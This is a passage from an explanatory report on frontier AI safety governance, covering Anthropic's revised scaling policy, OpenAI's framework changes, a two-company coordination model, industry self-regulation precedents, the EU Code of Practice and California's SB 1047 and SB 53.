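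The result is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals for security, safeguards and other areas. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress openly. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be enough of a penalty for missing the goals. He thinks the same penalties gave the old policy most of its force, since staff had never really sacrificed everything else to meet it.

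Critics reply that this lets the company set its own standard. Drafters who ask busy teams what they can manage will hear mostly about things that don't slow anyone down. Karnofsky partly agrees, acknowledging that a company free to do the right thing is also free to do nothing, and that the new text does not force anyone to write a good roadmap.

The roadmap's first weeks give the critics some support. By 2 April 2026, just over five weeks after publishing it, Anthropic had met two of its goals: launching several "moonshot" research projects on security, and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A goal of launching projects is easy to meet, even if the projects are bold, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for the work itself. Other goals are more ambitious. For example, Anthropic wants an attack-testing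 method that outperforms the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. It should be fairly easy to check whether the company has met that goal.

More fundamentally, the critics are right because what a company can achieve depends on how much expense and delay it will accept. Early in 2026, someone at OpenAI who proposed stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks and adding 20% to the cost of running monitored models might well have been told that this was unrealistic. By August the company was doing both. The technology had not changed much in those months, but the leadership had become willing to accept more expense and delay. A target based on what staff consider achievable will therefore reflect what their managers were willing to accept at the time.

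Karnofsky's best answer is that strict promises would not bind such a company either. If its leaders don't care about the risk, they will abandon a commitment as soon as it becomes painful. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. He would rather companies compete on the quality of what they publish, with employees who believe in the work setting the example.

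Keeping two lists, one of what the company will do and one of what would make its models safe, would help readers see the gap. Anthropic does this. It now publishes the second, more demanding list as recommendations for the whole industry, and it must address any gap between that list and its own safeguards in its regular risk reports. A company that writes both lists can still understate the gap. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. As a result, at least one decision about scrutiny doesn't depend on managers who are under pressure to launch.

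### New practices before a new text

Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 standard in 2023 and spent about the next year and a half working out how to meet it. OpenAI changed its practices first, in the summer of 2026, and announced that it would rewrite its framework to match.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the company's stricter safeguards to the July attack and the early evidence about Astra. According to Constantin, most of the existing framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. The rewrite was supposed to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment.

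There is no clear sign that the new framework had appeared by mid-November. OpenAI used the old one to classify Astra on 1 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration for AI and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described the practices in more detail. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its safety standards.

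Drafters who write the text last will know what the monitoring costs and which rules researchers will accept, so they are less likely to promise something nobody can do. Writing it last also meant that OpenAI did not have to spend months on wording while its training systems remained insecure.

In the meantime, staff and outsiders have less to hold the company to. An employee who thinks a review was too lenient can point to a blog post, which managers can more easily treat as a description than as a rule. The November post is also worded more loosely than the framework in at least one place. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group oversees the whole process and recommends safeguards. The November post says only that the company's determinations about whether its protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group. This may be careless drafting, or some decisions may no longer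 go to the group at all.

Staff also have to work with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for its legal duties. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Until the rewrite is finished, someone evaluating a new model may have to consult the legal document, the Preparedness Framework, which the company considers out of date, and a series of newer announcements. If these conflict on an ambiguous test result, the evaluator will need to know which one counts, or at least whom to ask.

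## What happens when competitors do not follow

A developer that delays a model until it is safe may lose customers to its rivals, while attackers can still use the rivals' models. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others to go first. Anthropic gave this as its main justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Why a costly safeguard depends on rivals

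Suppose two companies are each about to train a dangerous model. Each can go ahead, or delay until it can protect the weights from theft. If neither delays, each suffers 4 units of harm, counting only the harm its managers care about. If both delay, that harm disappears and each loses 1 unit of revenue. If only one delays, each still suffers 3 units of harm, because a thief can steal the rival's model, and the company that delays also loses 3 units of business to that rival.

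| | Rival delays | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | −1 for each | −6 for the company, 0 for the rival |
| Company goes ahead | 0 for the company, −6 for the rival | −4 for each |

Each company does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. It loses nothing instead of 1 unit if the other delays, and 4 units instead of 6 if the other goes ahead. Both therefore go ahead and lose 4 units each, although both would rather have delayed and lost 1, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

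A company will adopt a safeguard without waiting for its competitors if the safeguard costs it less than the 1 unit of harm it avoids by acting alone. The ASL-3 filter, which Anthropic built at what it considered a reasonable cost, is probably one of these safeguards. For more expensive safeguards, the companies need some kind of agreement. If each promises to delay only if the other does, and each can check that the other is complying, then each loses 1 unit if they delay and 4 if they don't, so both will delay.

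Karnofsky thinks today's industry does not fit this model, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. In the example, a rival that does not believe in the risk counts only the money. It breaks even if both go ahead, loses 1 unit if both delay, and gains 3 if it goes ahead alone. It would therefore refuse a mutual delay even if checking were perfect.

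Karnofsky also expects that a company that paused alone would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He has not named the rivals he has in mind, so outsiders can't test the claim, and his employer benefits commercially if people accept it. But a single such rival, if close enough to the frontier, could undo an agreement among all the other companies.

### What Anthropic had promised

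Anthropic described its old policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that this meant Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

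Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause for dangerous rivals. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent. The October 2024 version was much easier to invoke. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

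METR had recommended a clause like this in its founding post. It wanted any company that used the clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, so the changes mostly concern what it would do about more capable models.

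| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting the weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own requirement at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic makes a written case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic removes this threshold |
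| A model can compress two years of AI progress into one | Anthropic must meet higher safety standards, which it had barely defined | Anthropic works towards its roadmap goals, and recommends that the industry make a strong case for safety |

Williams and Freund also point out that, under its old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if its rivals were careless. It now begins with looser requirements and tightens them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

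Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and dropped its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggested that the company might no longer expect these to cause a catastrophe. Six months later, OpenAI placed Astra at its "critical" level for cybersecurity.

Besides the roadmap, the main addition is a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Companies usually describe each new model's abilities and test results, but in a Risk Report Anthropic also has to estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it.

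Part of the escape clause remains in these reports. Anthropic may decide that AI across the industry is very risky and still go ahead, partly because its rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must then compare its safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

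### Evidence, politics and impossible requirements

Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would be a turning point for the whole industry. The company would apply the safeguards itself, then use its test results to persuade governments and other companies to require them too. It gave three reasons why this plan had failed.

The evidence on biological risk was too ambiguous to be persuasive. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. A company can apply safeguards as a precaution while it is unsure of the risk, but its uncertainty is a weak argument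 for requiring other companies to adopt them too.

Governments had also turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress at the US federal level.

Finally, the higher safety levels might require measures that no company could take alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, whose strictest security standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects it to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so loosely that it was certain to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

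This last reason is incomplete, because Anthropic also changed SL4, the standard below SL5, into a recommendation, and RAND's statement about SL5 does not show that SL4 is impossible. The case against SL4 depends mostly on Karnofsky's judgement about protection against states.

The political reason is partly circular, because a leading developer can influence the political climate. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have moved governments to act. Karnofsky thinks the evidence was too weak for a pause to have that effect. He may be right about early 2026, but a clearer test result or a serious accident would change the answer.

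### Whether the company broke a promise

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but later accepted it. They compare three options for Anthropic if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the best of the three. They were less troubled than other critics because they had never thought a pause was likely.

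Like the roadmap's other critics, they still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, and also that outside review of a Risk Report is required only in narrow circumstances. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that would have demanded little of it, such as a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals, or board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. And if collective action is really the problem, they argued, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

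Other critics objected less to the decision than to what Anthropic had let people believe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their arguments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and noted that essentially nobody wanted the company to pause just because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and approved of abandoning it, but he also thought people should hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its word.

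Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect itself against state-backed hackers. In an earlier online exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. He also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force the company to pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on this, and its estimate had fallen to about 0% by April 2026. Hubinger has since replied that he was describing where the lines were and had not claimed Anthropic would never move them.

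The escape clause does not settle this dispute. As Mowshowitz points out, the 2024 version let Anthropic cross a threshold after a careless rival had done so, while the new policy can let it cross first. Karnofsky answers that revising the policy was never easy, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took him a year. Even Habryka accepts that Karnofsky had always described the policy as less than binding. But a reader in 2024 could not have known that Karnofsky's interpretation would prevail over Hubinger's.

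Anthropic may therefore have made the right decision and still damaged its credibility. In the two-company example, each company delays only if it believes the other will. A developer that has withdrawn one promise because it was too burdensome will find it harder to persuade a rival to rely on the next. This is a particular problem for a company that wants collective action.

### What the competitor clauses allow

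OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also made allowances for careless rivals, both of them before Anthropic's revision.

| Framework | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements, after confirming that the risk has really changed, and must say so publicly |
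| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | May decide not to adopt some of its own |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses the lead |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | All competitors with such models can show that they are safe | Must match them, and delay if necessary |
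| Anthropic, February 2026 | A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can see the public release that triggers the clause, but OpenAI itself judges the overall risk.

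DeepMind called some of its measures recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Anthropic moved close to this position a year later. DeepMind was criticized much less for it than Anthropic was, perhaps because DeepMind had never promised as much.

Anthropic's clauses are the only ones here that can make a company stricter, but they leave a large gap. Suppose three developers are a few months apart, and one of them can't show that its models are safe. Then nobody has a clear lead and not everybody is careful, so Anthropic has not promised to delay. Competition is also fiercest in this situation. Even when a clause applies, Anthropic may not know, because it would need to know what its rivals are training in private and how well they protect it. Karnofsky regards the clauses as a statement of intent and does not expect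 them to solve the coordination problem.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Companies in other industries have tried to solve similar problems by writing common rules and watching one another. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt.

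Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of the programme with those of other chemical firms. Members did not improve faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. The programme had no explicit penalties for breaking its codes, so a company with a poor record could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without changing its practices.

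After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit plants and grade them. Chief executives learned how their plants compared with others, which embarrassed those at the bottom. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators feared that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

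A government regulator also backed INPO. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the management of the plant's owner in a letter to its board, and the company's top executives soon left.

A catastrophe at one AI developer could bring strict rules for all of them, so each has some stake in the others' safety. But a developer that holds back a model may well lose customers to a competitor. Most American electricity companies in the 1980s did not face this risk when they closed a reactor for repairs, because they had local monopolies.

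Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies keep such promises. They studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Sites with poor records were less likely to follow through.

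Short and Toffel's results come from factories, where officials knew what to inspect, so they may not apply to AI. If they do, the developer with the worst safety record is the least likely to keep its promises under a voluntary agreement, even though those promises matter most to everyone else.

### Pledges and proposals in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the world slow AI development enough for safety work to keep up. Under his plan, companies would give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, democratic governments would manage the pace of development with industry, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

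Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices push its rivals to copy them. He says he has also seen this in recruitment, where companies usually become much more interested in a practice after candidates tell them it attracted them to Anthropic instead.

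OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements, and a common way of reporting incidents.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it looks more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care than the nuclear industry's INPO. The auditor could make a difference, but only if it can report bad news and somebody acts on it.

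In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an outside evaluator, assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Rivals and legislators could hardly have learned this from public releases alone.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law for the most advanced developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists its five principles:

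- Companies assess the risks before they start training or using an advanced model internally, as well as before they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or a third party that it approves, tests the models and audits the companies. The authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- After a large advance in ability, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation.
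- Models above a given level of ability have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities can stop their training or deployment if they do not.

This answers much of Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for regulation, although it took nine months. Some critics still find it too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control, and says that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose one.

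Anthropic's own steps are more modest than the law it wants. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is consistent with the two-company example, since a company acting alone will accept only as much delay as its competitive position allows.

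*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to start. But the post also gives a reason to believe the company, which had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors.

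OpenAI published its proposal within hours of Amodei's. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each in a series of capability thresholds, and society could move the limits as safety methods improved. People Matters reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

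OpenAI's reasoning about rivals is close to Anthropic's. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Common standards would keep companies from falling behind because they are careful.

Common standards also need a common measure of ability. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, according to the Greek technology site Infocom, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI also calculates its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A rival that doubted the scores would have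 little reason to hold back because of them.

OpenAI leaves open who would enforce its limits, whereas Amodei wants the authorities to be able to stop a company. In the two-company example, a company that worries about the risk gains at most 2 units by going ahead, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 would persuade it to delay whatever its rival did. The rival that cares only about money gains up to 4 units, so its penalty would have to be more than 4, or more than 8 if the regulator caught only half of the violations. Developers in other countries would escape the penalty unless their own governments passed a similar law.

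## Drafting rules with companies, critics and legislators in Europe and California

When Amodei and Altman called for new laws in late 2026, the European Union and three American states had already turned parts of the companies' safety frameworks into public rules. The EU had thirteen experts write a detailed code and asked about a thousand participants to comment during the drafting. California's governor vetoed a strict bill and asked a group of academics for advice, and the legislature then passed a much lighter bill. Companies lobbied in both places, and several of the duties they disliked most were weakened or dropped. It is hard to tell whether consultation, lobbying or a change in politics was responsible.

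### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against attack. The Act leaves most of the details of how to do this to a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says that companies that sign the Code to show they comply with the Act will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

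The Commission's AI Office ran the process and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups. Euronews (2024) reported that they included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald the one on risk assessment, Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Schaake the one on company governance.

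| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens a consultation and invites people to take part |
| 30 September | Nearly 1,000 participants attend the first plenary, held online |
| 23 October | The chairs hold their first workshop with model developers |
| 14 November | First draft, with comments due in two weeks |
| 19 December | Second draft, with comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March |
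| 10 July | Final text |
| 1 August | The Commission publishes its opinion that the Code is adequate |

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a drafting cycle that the AI Office planned to repeat three times. In each round, the chairs published a draft, the working groups discussed it online, participants commented in writing, and the chairs wrote the next version. The last cycle overran, and the final text came ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

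Each working group had about 300 members, but only ten people, chosen in advance, could speak at a meeting, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The others could answer polls, type questions and fill in a questionnaire. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions on the first draft. The chairs had three weeks after the comment period ended to produce the next draft, so they had to read about seventeen submissions a day while rewriting the text.

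The Code still took only 283 days from the first plenary to the final text, compared with the average of 1,013 days that Coglianese found for the EPA's negotiated rules. The comparison is rough, because the Code explains a law that already existed. But the European chairs, unlike the American committees, could also finish a draft without anyone's agreement.

### What changed between the drafts

The second draft reorganised the text into objectives, commitments and measures, and added examples of performance indicators to show whether a company was succeeding. The chairs also tried to match the duties to the size of the company. The final Code has twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models. The final Code dropped the performance indicators, which the Commission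 accepted because companies were at an early stage and differed in what they could do.

The drafters and the companies argued most openly about outside testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington research institute, describes the dispute. The Act lets a developer evaluate its own model, so companies said that a duty to use outside evaluators went beyond the law. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluation unless the new model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. Few organisations can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, so the second exception could apply often.

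Some legislators thought the drafters had conceded too much. In March 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament, several of whom had helped to shape the Act, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. They protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that legislators had agreed on, as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025) reports. They blamed lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025).

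### Access to the drafters

Model developers could attend the working groups like everyone else, but they also met the chairs in separate workshops, the first of which took place three weeks before the first draft. The AI Office justified this in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) by noting that the Code is mainly addressed to these companies. The argument is reasonable, since only a developer knows how long a test takes or how a filter affects its service. The chairs shared the minutes with all participants.

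MediaLaws complains that the chairs held no such workshops for civil society groups, academics or people affected by AI, and that the tight schedule favoured large organisations with staff to spare. When the third draft appeared, the chairs did plan to invite civil society organisations as well, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), but by then the developers had already discussed two drafts with the chairs.

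Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers and concluded that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The same groups complained to the European Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting was ending.

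Writers had a particular interest in the copyright chapter, which requires developers to keep known piracy sites out of their training data and to respect websites' machine-readable requests not to be copied. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council called the drafting procedure flawed and said it favoured the AI industry.

Other participants were satisfied, including the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies helped to found. It commented on several drafts and says in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that the final text reflects most of its recommendations. Chatham House found in *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) that some observers praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

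These accounts can all be true. An organisation may get most of its recommendations accepted because they are easy to adopt, while a company gets only its most important one. Access also does not prove influence. To show that lobbying changed the Code, a critic would need to find a duty in one draft, a company's objection to it, and a weaker duty in the next. The dispute over outside evaluators comes closest to providing this evidence, but the chairs may have added the exceptions because they thought them sensible. The American government was also pushing against the Code, and its mission in Brussels sent the Commission a critical letter, so the companies' influence is hard to isolate.

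The experiment in Vietnam suggested that asking for comments can make companies more open to a regulator even if the comments change little. The consulted firms there had no reason to think that their competitors had better access, whereas many participants in Europe came to believe that theirs did. This belief may have reduced the legitimacy that consultation was supposed to give the Code.

### Who signed the Code

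By early August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign and said that the Code went far beyond the Act.

Meta lobbied against the text, saw it revised, and still refused to sign it. A company that does not sign remains bound by the AI Act, so it gains less by refusing, and the drafters had less need to make concessions. Mistral, by contrast, signed the code, which is built around safety frameworks, but had not published a framework of its own by December 2025.

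### California's first bill

Californian legislators started with stricter duties. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable severe harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Companies that rent out computing power would also have had to check whether a customer meant to train a model of this size.

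The law would have required the imaginary developer with the weapons filter to do more than follow its own policy. If the filter failed its tests and the model could still help an amateur make a weapon, the law could have forbidden the release. If the developer released the model anyway and people died, the state's attorney general could have sued.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments. After legislators made several of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Bengio and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported the bill. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. The legislators who negotiated the AI Act never considered duties for computing providers or a compulsory shutdown.

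Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) began his argument by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that companies should have to adopt safety protocols. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading.

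Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### An expert report and a lighter law

Newsom then asked three academic leaders to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for three weeks, and released the final report in June. Unlike the European drafters, the group was not writing a binding text, so it could consult without bargaining. It left Wiener and the companies to argue about the duties afterwards.

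The report recommended openness about how companies assess and reduce risks, reporting of serious incidents, independent evaluation, and protection for employees who raise concerns. It compared AI developers with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about cancer. It advised against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.

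Wiener's second bill, SB 53, follows this approach. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The fullest account of both bills is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis legislative staff wrote for the final committee hearing.

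| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, computing providers and auditors | Developers, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Liability | Developers can be liable if a model causes death, injury or damage, or imminently threatens public safety | No new liability for the harm itself, only for breaking the law's own rules |
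| Testing | A required assessment before release, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | The developer describes its own tests, follows that description and publishes a summary of the results |
| Audits | An outside auditor checks compliance | None, but the developer says how far it involved outsiders |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Reporting | Incidents within 72 hours | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
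| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat offences | Up to $1 million for each violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the older bill's maximum penalty would have been $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence. SB 53's maximum is fixed at $1 million, so it matters less as a company grows. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that amount in about eighteen hours.

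The developer of the weapons filter now has an easier task. It has to explain in its framework how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it reduces the danger, and then do what it wrote. If it promised to stop 95% of test attacks and stopped only 60%, it has broken the law, but if it promised only "adequate safeguards", a weak filter may well comply. The penalty therefore gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, which is already the main weakness of the frameworks.

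SB 53 sets some duties itself rather than leaving them to each company. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger.

### Separating advice from pressure

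Between the two bills, the governor received an expert report, companies kept lobbying, Wiener narrowed his proposal, and the political climate changed. Two bills are too few to measure how much each of these factors mattered. The details of SB 53 are more informative, because on several points the report's recommendations differed from what the industry wanted.

| Issue | Expert report | Industry groups | Result in SB 53 |
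|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Recommended compulsory reports from developers | Wanted a more flexible deadline | Compulsory, within 15 days |
| Employees who report dangers that break no law | Suggested considering protection for them | Thought existing law was enough | Protected, but contractors are not |
| Independent checks | Stressed their importance | Opposition led to their removal | Legislators dropped audits planned from 2030 |
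| Limiting duties to large companies | Advised against it | Also objected to it | Kept, with the revenue limit raised from $100 million to $500 million |
| Risks from internal use | Called oversight critical | Feared that sensitive information would leak | Confidential summaries for the state instead of public ones |

The report seems to have influenced which subjects the law covers, while opposition weakened some of the duties on those subjects. The committee's staff list about a dozen late changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". Besides the changes in the table, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered with a yearly recommendation from another department. None of these changes came from the report, and dropping the audits went against its advice.

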